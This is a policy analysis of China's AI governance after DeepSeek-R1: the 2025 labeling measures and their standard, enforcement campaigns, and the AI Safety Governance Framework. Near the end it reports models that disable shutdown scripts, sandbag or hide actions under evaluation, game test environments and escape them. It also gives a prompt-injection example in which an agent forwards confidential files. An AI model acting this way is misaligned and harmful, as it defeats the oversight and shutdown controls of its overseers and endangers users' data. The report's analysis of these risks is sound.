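# China's AI safety standards and labeling rules after DeepSeek

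## Why did DeepSeek raise doubts about China's commitment to AI safety?

DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese startup with ties to a hedge fund, released the AI model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and it performed about as well as the most advanced American models of the time.

When DeepSeek released R1, China had been regulating AI for about three years. Its binding rules mostly governed what AI systems could show or say to the public. Some Chinese scientists and officials had also begun to discuss frontier risks, meaning possible large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, automated cyberattacks or a loss of human control. After the release, observers outside China asked whether Beijing would give safety less priority to develop AI faster.

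### The official response

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. DeepSeek released all its models this way, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from January 2025. The company's free assistant, launched that month, set off a worldwide selloff in technology stocks.

Chinese officials quickly embraced DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his views on government policy at an official symposium in January. On 17 February he was among the entrepreneurs who met President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). The same newspaper reported that local officials had been told to use DeepSeek when making decisions, the first time anyone had urged them to use a particular model. By early February, Shenzhen's Longgang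 district was running R1 on its own systems for more than 20,000 civil servants (China Daily, 2025). *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. Guiyang used it for a public hotline and to dispatch emergency services. Beijing's city government presented its version, which answers questions from businesses, as an "AI civil servant".

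Chinese leaders kept talking about safety during the same weeks. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier for science and technology, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a term for a likely but neglected danger. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. In late February the government added AI to the risks that officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, and Xi discussed AI safety at a Politburo session on public security. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, describes these events in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But the premier's annual work report in March, which sets the government's priorities for the year, promoted AI applications and left out safety. The doubts arose because much more effort was going into adoption than into safety,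 although no senior official had disowned safety.

### Two predictions

One prediction was that DeepSeek's success would push China's policy toward faster AI development and adoption. The economy was weak, and R1 offered a cheap way to spread AI through it, since a province could build on a free model instead of training its own. Another prediction was that it would lead to more regulation, because a government that no longer feared falling behind would be more willing to burden its companies.

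In a July 2025 paper, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that Chinese AI policy follows a cycle driven by the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. Beijing loosens its rules to encourage growth when both are weak and tightens control when both are strong.

The paper's history runs through four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020 the government poured money into AI and regulated it very little. Leaders believed that China was still catching up.
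- From 2020 to late 2022 Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. Regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant, and wrote China's first rules on algorithms.
- ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind, in a year when growth dropped to 3.1%. Regulators published a very strict draft on generative AI in April 2023, then softened it by July after scholars and companies objected.
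- With R1, confidence returned but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025, compared with a year earlier.

The account fits the main dates, but it is weak evidence for a forecast. It contains one clear tightening and one clear loosening, and both times the two drivers pushed policy in the same direction, so it can't show which driver has more influence when they conflict. Carnegie recognized this, called the situation unfamiliar and left the outcome open. The loosening of 2023 was also relative, since it ended with a new binding regulation.

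Carnegie found early signs of control in 2025. Provincial authorities were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff had reportedly surrendered their passports. Carnegie also pointed to the binding rules on labeling AI-generated content that regulators adopted in March 2025, but these extend a labeling regime from 2022, so R1 can hardly be their main cause. The earlier tightening focused on corporate power and control of information. If the second prediction came true and the new controls had the same focus, China would have more AI regulation but not necessarily more protection against frontier risks.

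### The evidence for acceleration

The best evidence for the first prediction is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. AI Plus had been a slogan for more than a year, and in July Carnegie had described it as a "policy meme" with no plan of action. The August plan set target penetration rates for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and it promises support for open-source models. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, coordinates the work.

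The plan turns to safety in the last of its 14 numbered points, which calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The technical problems it names are opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It does not mention weapons or loss of control. The point before it is mostly about finance, but also promises to advance legislation and to "optimize" security assessments and the filing of AI services with regulators. "Optimize" could equally mean making these procedures lighter or making them better. The plan is clearly meant to promote adoption, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing was giving up on safety, because one would not expect detailed safety rules in an industrial plan.

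The other main piece of evidence is that China has not passed a national AI law. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work toward an Artificial Intelligence Law, which legal scholars debated in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Its 2024 plan scheduled a draft for submission to the legislature that year, according to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. In May 2025 a new plan dropped the draft and referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", as Concordia AI noted in a later issue of its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025). The plan's annex, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), lists 16 draft laws for submission, none of them on AI.

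China's legislature did not make AI a higher priority in 2025. Most laws pass through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC). Its *2025 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2025) lists 14 bills for continued review and 23 for a first reading. AI appears below these, among projects for research and drafting that the committee may take up if circumstances allow. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder".

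DeepSeek does not explain all of this. The legislature used similar wording in 2024 and 2025, so the change was in the cabinet's plan. Carnegie dates the decision to delay a comprehensive law to the years between ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, replied that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. Zhang was the lead author of a scholars' draft of the AI law, so is well informed but not neutral. In two essays in the official press, which Concordia AI summarized, Zhang argued that legislative plans can change. The state could add AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as the road traffic law, and issue small, targeted regulations, with a comprehensive law to come later.

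Later events have partly confirmed this. In August 2026, legislators began reviewing a road traffic amendment with a new chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026). Regulators also issued measures on AI companions and other humanlike systems. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, cited these measures as the latest example of targeted rulemaking, but still described all this as a transition toward a comprehensive legal framework.

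China has not yet adopted that framework. The cabinet's 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), uses stronger wording, promising to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but its listed drafts still do not include an AI law. The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026) again lists AI as a project for research. In November 2026, the committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others. The AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the ratification of a treaty to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

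Even if China passed an AI law, it might not focus on safety. Two Chinese legal scholars interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) wanted legislators to focus for now on removing barriers to AI development and filling legal gaps in areas such as data, intellectual property and liability. The lack of an AI law is therefore a poor measure of China's commitment to safety, which is better judged by its existing rules.

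### Who writes the rules, and which ones bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It began by managing online content and expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms as regulation tightened from 2020 to 2022. Companies must file their AI models with the CAC before launching them in China, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language.

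National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance. It turns the CAC's regulations, which tend to be broad, into technical detail that companies can follow. It also publishes its own guidance, including the AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) dates the second version to 15 September 2025, less than a month after the State Council finished the AI Plus plan.

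These bodies produce documents of very different legal force. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must companies comply? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | The Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental measures | The CAC and other agencies | Yes | The labeling measures |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes, on technical points | The standard that accompanies the labeling measures |
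| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Not formally | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Guidance document | TC260 and similar bodies | No | The framework |

The State Council can also issue administrative regulations, which rank below laws but above departmental measures. China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information apply to AI, and a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article specifically on AI, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

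The distinction between recommended and required standards is less clear in practice than the table suggests. Three recommended standards for generative AI took effect in November 2025, and AI Safety in China describes them as de facto requirements. To register a service, companies must submit material that the standards call for, such as lists of blocked keywords and the test questions they used, so a company that ignored the standards would have trouble getting its product approved.

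Three sets of departmental rules on AI were already in force before 2025:

- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022):** platforms must file their algorithms with the regulator and let users turn off personalized recommendations.
- **Deep synthesis (January 2023):** providers of tools that make realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results and verify users' real names.
- **Generative AI (August 2023):** companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public are responsible for the content these produce. Zhang notes that the rules focus on services and leave room for developers to keep improving the underlying models.

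### One word for safety and security

Even a binding document with "AI safety" in its English title may have little to do with frontier risks. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from deliberate harm). The translator of the State Council's AI Plus plan chose between the two case by case.

In Chinese policy, *anquan*, the word translated as "safety," also covers the security of the political system. The recommended standard for generative AI services lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." The China Media Project found that a set of sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The project used this finding to challenge Western researchers who saw Chinese and foreign views of AI safety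 converging. The researchers' evidence included a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. Ten of the 17 had also contributed to the generative AI standards, so they knew that *anquan* covered censorship.

The pledge still has some substance. The signatories promised to fund safety teams and to test their models for dangerous behavior, and Carnegie found that senior Chinese experts with close government ties were increasingly concerned about catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. But the word "safety" now covers both those risks and political censorship, sometimes within a single document, so readers have to check the document's list of risks to see which the drafters meant.

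## What do the labeling rules require, and which harms do they address?

The labeling measures are 14 short articles on marking content made with AI. The CAC released a draft in September 2024 and took comments until 14 October, China Daily (2024) reported. It issued the final text on 14 March 2025 with the Ministry of Public Security, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The measures determine who must label what, and the standard specifies the form of the labels, including the height of the lettering.

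### The harms behind the rules

The first article of the measures gives broad aims, such as protecting citizens' lawful rights and the public interest, but the measures contain no list of risks (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025, translation in the AGORA database). A CAC official was more specific, saying that AI tools had helped to spread false information and that labels would alert the public and help trace content to its source (zgm.cn, 2025). *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect* (Qiao, 2025) reports that the authorities also cited fraud and impersonation.

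Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) gives a mild example of unlabeled AI content misleading people. In August 2025, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an unlabeled AI video of a "new Maybach". Old friends believed it and phoned to ask him for loans.

All these harms come from people mistaking AI content for real content. The rules therefore cover what a model produces and don't require tests for dangerous capabilities. Article 12 mentions safety assessments only to require that companies undergoing one submit their labeling materials. A model that gave detailed help with a weapon would satisfy both the measures and the standard as long as its answers were labeled correctly.

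### What each party must do

Service providers, the companies that offer AI generation to the public, have the most duties. They must put an implicit label, which users do not normally see, in the metadata of the files they generate. They must add an explicit label, which users can see or hear, only where the service might confuse or mislead the public. That category is broad, and the standard's examples include chatbots, cloned voices, swapped faces, and image, music and video generators. Press reports such as Qiao's simplify the rule a little by describing both kinds of label as mandatory for all AI content.

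If users can download or export the content, the file must contain the explicit label. Providers must also explain their labels in the user agreement.

The other parties have these duties:

- **Platforms that distribute content** must check uploads for implicit labels, add notices of their own and give users a way to declare AI content.
- **App stores** must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labeling materials.
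- **Users** who publish AI content must declare it and label it with the platform's tool.

The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service to the public. This definition excludes a person who downloads an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's, and runs it privately. No provider labels that output, so if the person posts it, whether it gets labeled depends on the person's honesty and the platform's ability to detect AI content.

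### The form of the labels

GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), requires written and spoken labels to contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, plus "generated" or "synthesized".

| Content | Form of the explicit label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The wording above, or a small "AI" mark | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
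| Image | Wording at least 5% as high as the shortest side | An edge or corner |
| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Wording at least 5% as high as the shortest side, shown for at least two seconds | An edge or corner of the opening picture; optional later on |
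| Chatbot or similar interface | A notice that stays on the screen | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen |

On an upright phone video 1,080 pixels wide, for example, the lettering must be at least 54 pixels high.

The implicit label is a line of text in the file's metadata, under a name that includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It must hold five pieces of information:

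- a value showing whether the content is AI-generated (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3)
- the name or code of the service provider
- the provider's unique number for the item
- the name or code of the platform that distributes it
- the platform's unique number for the item.

None of these fields names the user. Two reserve fields can hold optional security data, such as a digital signature to protect the label's integrity. The standard also allows, but does not require, digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself.

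### From the generator to the platform

Suppose a user asks an AI service for a video of a flood that never happened. The service shows "AI-generated" in a corner of the video for the first two seconds. It also writes the value 1, its own name and an ID number for the video in the metadata. Since no platform has handled the file yet, the service enters the same name and number in the fields meant for the platform.

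The user then uploads the video to a social media platform, which must check the metadata. Article 6 of the measures covers three situations:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must add near the video | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label identifying the video as AI-generated | The video is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI use | The video may be AI-generated | 2 |
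| No implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other signs of AI | The video is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In each case, the platform also adds to the metadata its name and the number it assigns to the video. When a user declares that a video is AI-generated, the platform labels it only as "may be" AI-generated, so the rules give more weight to metadata than to a user's declaration.

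If the platform finds nothing, the flood video appears without a notice. Neither the measures nor the standard sets a minimum detection rate, so it is unclear how many AI videos a platform may miss before it breaks the rules. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the Oxford China Policy Lab (2026) calls the missing minimum a gap, though not one unique to China.

### Unlabeled output and the ban on tampering

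Under Article 9, a user may ask a provider for content without an explicit label. An artist, for instance, might want an image without one but still plan to tell viewers that it was made with AI. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labeling, and the provider must keep records for at least six months. The implicit label must stay in the file.

Some companies charge for the exception. The Oxford China Policy Lab found that ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina (Jimeng in Chinese) puts watermarks on free users' content and gives paying users copies without them. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the watermark-free option. The measures do not regulate the price, but a paid option gives companies a reason to treat the visible label as a nuisance that customers will pay to avoid.

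Article 10 prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or from supplying tools for doing so. The measures do not define "maliciously", and Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and regulations.

### How companies responded

DeepSeek announced visible and hidden labels on 1 September 2025 and barred users from removing or faking them, according to Gizmochina's *DeepSeek now slaps AI labels on all content* (2025). DeepSeek also published a guide to how it trains its models and what data it uses, though the labeling measures do not require one.

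Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Kuaishou now ask users to declare AI content, and the audio platform Ximalaya adds spoken notices, Xinhua reported. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), Douyin also looks for undeclared AI material and inserts hidden labels. WeChat told creators to declare AI content and prohibited tampering with the labels its tools add, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The CAC's Shanghai branch organized more than 30 AI companies to recognize and verify one another's hidden labels, according to Qiao.

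Four months after the rules took effect, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and other major services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, according to Xinhua. Social media platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. People never post most of what a chatbot writes for them, so the difference between these figures does not measure evasion. The figures show that large providers built labeling into their products quickly, but not how much AI content on social media still lacks a label.

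### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC began a three-month campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2025, before the labeling measures took effect (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign*). On 20 June, the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts.

These 3,500 cases included offenses other than labeling failures. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, a China Daily report on the CAC's release, lists the main targets as deepfakes and voice cloning that infringed on the public's rights, and unlabeled AI content that misled people. Jiang does not break down the national total by offense. Shanghai's regulators also pursued tools that "undress" people in photographs and unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai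 cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

The totals are also hard to compare. Platforms in Zhejiang province alone blocked or removed 25.5 million pieces of content and user queries. That is many times the national figure, so the CAC must have counted these separately.

The CAC began to enforce the measures after September 2025. In November it issued warnings, ordered corrections and had apps removed from stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). In February 2026 it announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 pieces of content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reported that the offenses included invented stories, fake incidents and impersonation of public figures.

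In April 2026 the CAC penalized three ByteDance products for labeling failures: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang, and Dreamina, the service that sells clean copies. Officials summoned those responsible, issued warnings and ordered corrections, but gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters. It is unclear whether Dreamina's paid option was involved.

Two days later the CAC started a four-month campaign whose targets included AI disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality AI content that officials called "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). By 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported. These totals also cover violent and vulgar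 material, so they are a poor measure of compliance with the labeling measures.

In May the CAC also began requiring people to choose a label before they can publish a short video (Xinhua, *China mandates content labeling for short videos*, 2026). The options include "AI-generated content", "fictional or dramatized content" and, for recordings of real events, "no label required". This makes it harder to forget a declaration, but users can still choose the wrong label on purpose.

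### How labels get lost

China requires hidden labels in a file's metadata but leaves watermarks optional. Metadata can be lost without any intent to deceive. A screenshot or a change of file format can erase it, and some social media sites remove it during upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). The same paper found that good watermarks survive more changes than metadata does.

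People also remove labels on purpose. Xinhua reporters found sellers openly offering to do this on Chinese shopping and social media sites, with basic tools costing as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40). The Oxford China Policy Lab found similar services, as well as free software. This weakens the rules most against fraud, because fraudsters have the most reason to remove labels. Labels probably do more against casual deception like the Maybach video.

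The hidden data can still help investigators when it survives. According to the state news agency Xinhua, a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University described a cross-border inquiry into AI-generated fake news in which tracing responsibility took 12 hours instead of the usual 72. This is only one case, and it comes from state media.

Once the metadata is gone, platforms have to rely on detection software and human reviewers. The Oxford China Policy Lab cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real photograph. The volume is also very large. The social media app Xiaohongshu (Rednote) receives more than 9 million posts a day. In early June 2026, the lab's researcher still found many unlabeled videos on Xiaohongshu and WeChat that were clearly AI-generated. This was an informal check, so it can't show what share of AI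 videos go unlabeled.

Platforms also make the opposite mistake. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that the platforms have marked their own writing as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it themselves.

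## What does the AI Safety Governance Framework say about extreme risks?

The labeling measures govern how companies mark AI-generated content, not what AI models can do. TC260 covers dangerous capabilities in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document it has issued every September since 2024. Each version lists AI risks, proposes technical remedies and offers guidance for developers, users and government bodies.

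| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Place of loss of control | One of the ethical risks of applications | A derivative risk and the subject of a new principle | As in 2.0, with related behavior also among the flaws of current models |
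| Grading | The general idea | Three factors and five levels | An appendix on grading, with the same three factors |
| Main additions | | Social effects, open-weight models, principles for trustworthy AI | AI agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks |

### Version 1.0 already mentioned AI escaping control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or reasoning that nobody can explain, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as leaked business secrets or propaganda, come from how people use it.

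Version 1.0 has no third class of risks, although some commentators say it does. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, for example, describes "derivative risks" as part of 1.0 and includes job losses and the electricity use of data centers among them. The text of 1.0 does not discuss electricity use, and its only reference to jobs is a vague remark that AI is changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education.

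The framework already covered extreme risks before version 2.0. The last of the 26 risks in 1.0 is that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Another is that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In 2024, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, credited 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

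The countermeasures in version 1.0 were much weaker than its warnings. A table at the end matches each risk with countermeasures. Its single line on AI that tries to seize control recommends efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. This would not cover a developer's experimental model, even though that model might be the most capable system in the country.

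Version 1.0 of the framework addresses weapons risks by asking companies to remove features that people might abuse and to trace what customers use their systems for. It also tells developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. Its most ambitious proposal, in the governance chapter, is to register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. TC260 did not specify the threshold.

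### Who wrote version 2.0

The CAC guided the work on version 2.0 of the framework. CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response center, led the drafting together with research institutes and companies, according to the CAC's announcement, as translated by Geopolitechs. Version 2.0 is formally a TC260 technical document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Singer (2025), reports that the acknowledgments name Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the companies that might later have to follow rules based on the framework helped to write it.

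The framework's preface attributes the update to breakthroughs that were "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Its examples are powerful reasoning models, and efficient open models that made AI much easier to deploy. DeepSeek's R1 was an open-weight reasoning model, so its success was probably one reason for the new version.

TC260 kept the two existing risk classes and added derivative risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC lists job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation. Jiang also found warnings about emotional dependence on humanlike AI and the disorderly construction of data centers, which uses up electricity, land and water. The earlier warning about AI seizing control now appears alongside these.

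### Risks and remedies in version 2.0

Sheehan and Singer regard the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures as the core of 2.0. The pairs are of very uneven quality.

**Weapons knowledge.** Version 2.0 warns of a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that this knowledge spreads, not that an AI system escapes. TC260 reasons that developers train models on huge collections of text, which may include the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems also look up outside documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could use the model's training and these documents to learn how to make a weapon.

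One remedy, which version 1.0 had already recommended, is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. This deals with only part of the risk that version 2.0 describes, because a model can still retrieve documents that were left out of its training data. Developers would also struggle to decide what to exclude, since much of the relevant chemistry and biology has ordinary uses in medicine and industry.

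Version 2.0 of the framework contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that flaws in a base model could pass to the products built on it, but also promoted open-source AI as a way to make China's supply chain more secure. Version 2.0 repeats the warning and adds that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

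The framework's remedy is a single sentence recommending better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer rightly find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment might help a company that builds on someone else's model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a sound model and removing its safeguards. The framework could have suggested that developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights, while they can still decide against release.

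The framework predicts a marked decline in demand for traditional labor as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy. This is much blunter than version 1.0's warning about employment and social change, and unusual for a government that was promoting AI throughout the economy at the time. Neither Jiang nor Sheehan and Singer mention a remedy. The table in version 1.0 paired its warning with emergency controls and measures against discrimination, neither of which would help someone who had lost a job.

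Version 2.0 of the framework repeats almost every item in version 1.0's warning about loss of control, including self-replication and power-seeking. It adds that AI's intelligence could leap suddenly and unexpectedly. It also proposes more concrete remedies than 1.0, recommending that developers build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" so that people can quickly stop a system in extreme situations.

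A stop button is more useful against a system that malfunctions visibly than against one that hides its actions or has copied itself elsewhere. The warning explicitly includes self-replication, so the remedy covers the milder forms of the risk better than the extreme ones.

### The principles for trustworthy AI

Version 1.0 had four governing principles: an inclusive but careful approach, agile governance, a combination of technology and management, and international cooperation. Version 2.0 added a fifth, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. An appendix on the fundamental principles for trustworthy AI supports this addition. Its first item is a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It also calls for value alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values.

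Two Chinese experts saw the greater emphasis on extreme risks as an important change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to Jiang. Wang argued that the main aim was now to keep the technology under human control, not just to prevent risks. In Wang's view, AI safety now includes the long-term survival of humanity as well as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation" (roughly, the use of information to manipulate people).

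Version 1.0 of the framework already included the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior. In version 2.0, TC260 turned a single entry at the end of a list into one of five principles for the whole document. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, overstated the novelty in writing that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, with those same two risks as examples.

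The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so the commentary is better evidence of how the regulator wants people to read 2.0 than of the framework's quality. The CAC's choice to emphasize human survival is still informative, because it could have promoted 2.0 as a guide to content control.

Neither the principles nor the list shows how Beijing would rank these dangers against the others. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in 2.0 and expect control of political content to remain the top priority. According to AI Safety in China, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That is one institution's view, but it shows that an official body can formally recognize a risk and still put off dealing with it.

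### How the grading scheme works

Version 1.0 suggested grading AI systems but gave no scheme. Version 2.0 grades the risk of a particular use of AI by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC translates the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Riskier uses are meant to face stricter safety measures.

The table applies the scheme to two invented cases. The grades are an illustration and do not come from TC260.

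| | A bookshop's writing assistant | An agent that runs a national power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Drafts event notices, which staff check | Switches power lines and balances supply |
| Level of intelligence | A small model that only writes text | An advanced model that plans and acts on its own |
| Scale | Five employees | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Likely level | Low | Extremely serious |

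A mistake by the grid agent could cut off hospitals before anyone has time to intervene, while a mistake by the bookshop's model only means that someone has to correct a notice. All three factors therefore point to the highest level for the grid agent.

The three factors are harder to apply when they point to different levels of risk. Suppose a company is testing its most advanced model internally before release. The model scores very high on intelligence but has few users and no public application. A regulator who weighted the factors equally might put it in the middle of the scale, even though an AI system could escape human control during testing as well as after release. The registration threshold proposed in version 1.0 would suit this case better because it depends on what a system can do, not on how many people use it.

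Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and a little bureaucratic. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt it, and ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, it invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard.

### Version 3.0 and the behavior of current models

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week. The CAC again guided the work, but the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology center as the drafting organizations. It does not mention CNCERT/CC.

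TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the risk of losing control of AI as a present problem, whereas versions 1.0 and 2.0 described loss of control as a future possibility. TC260 warns in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own progress by helping to make better AI systems. It asks whether the pace and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

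The list of inherent risks now includes models whose behavior departs from what their developers intended. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A special box gives three examples from industry reports, without naming the models:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
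- Some recognized that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

The one-click stop, the main remedy in version 2.0, is of little use if a model can disable it, as in the first example. The second example is a problem for the whole approach, because regulators can't grade a system's risk correctly if it hides its abilities. TC260 acknowledges this in general terms, writing that such behavior poses new challenges to controlling, interrupting and safety-testing AI systems.

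Version 3.0 also gives cyberattacks far more attention. In version 1.0, TC260 warned about people using AI to attack computer systems. Version 3.0 adds attacks that no person intends. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, might break into another system because doing so would help it reach a legitimate goal. TC260 warns that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning, and notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks in research and tests.

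A new appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with two for the principles for trustworthy AI. The main text divides these risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and false or stolen memories. For example, an office agent with access to a company's email might read a web page containing hidden instructions and forward confidential files to an attacker. Most of these risks are ordinary computer security problems that engineers know how to work on, which may explain why agents get much more space than risks to human survival.

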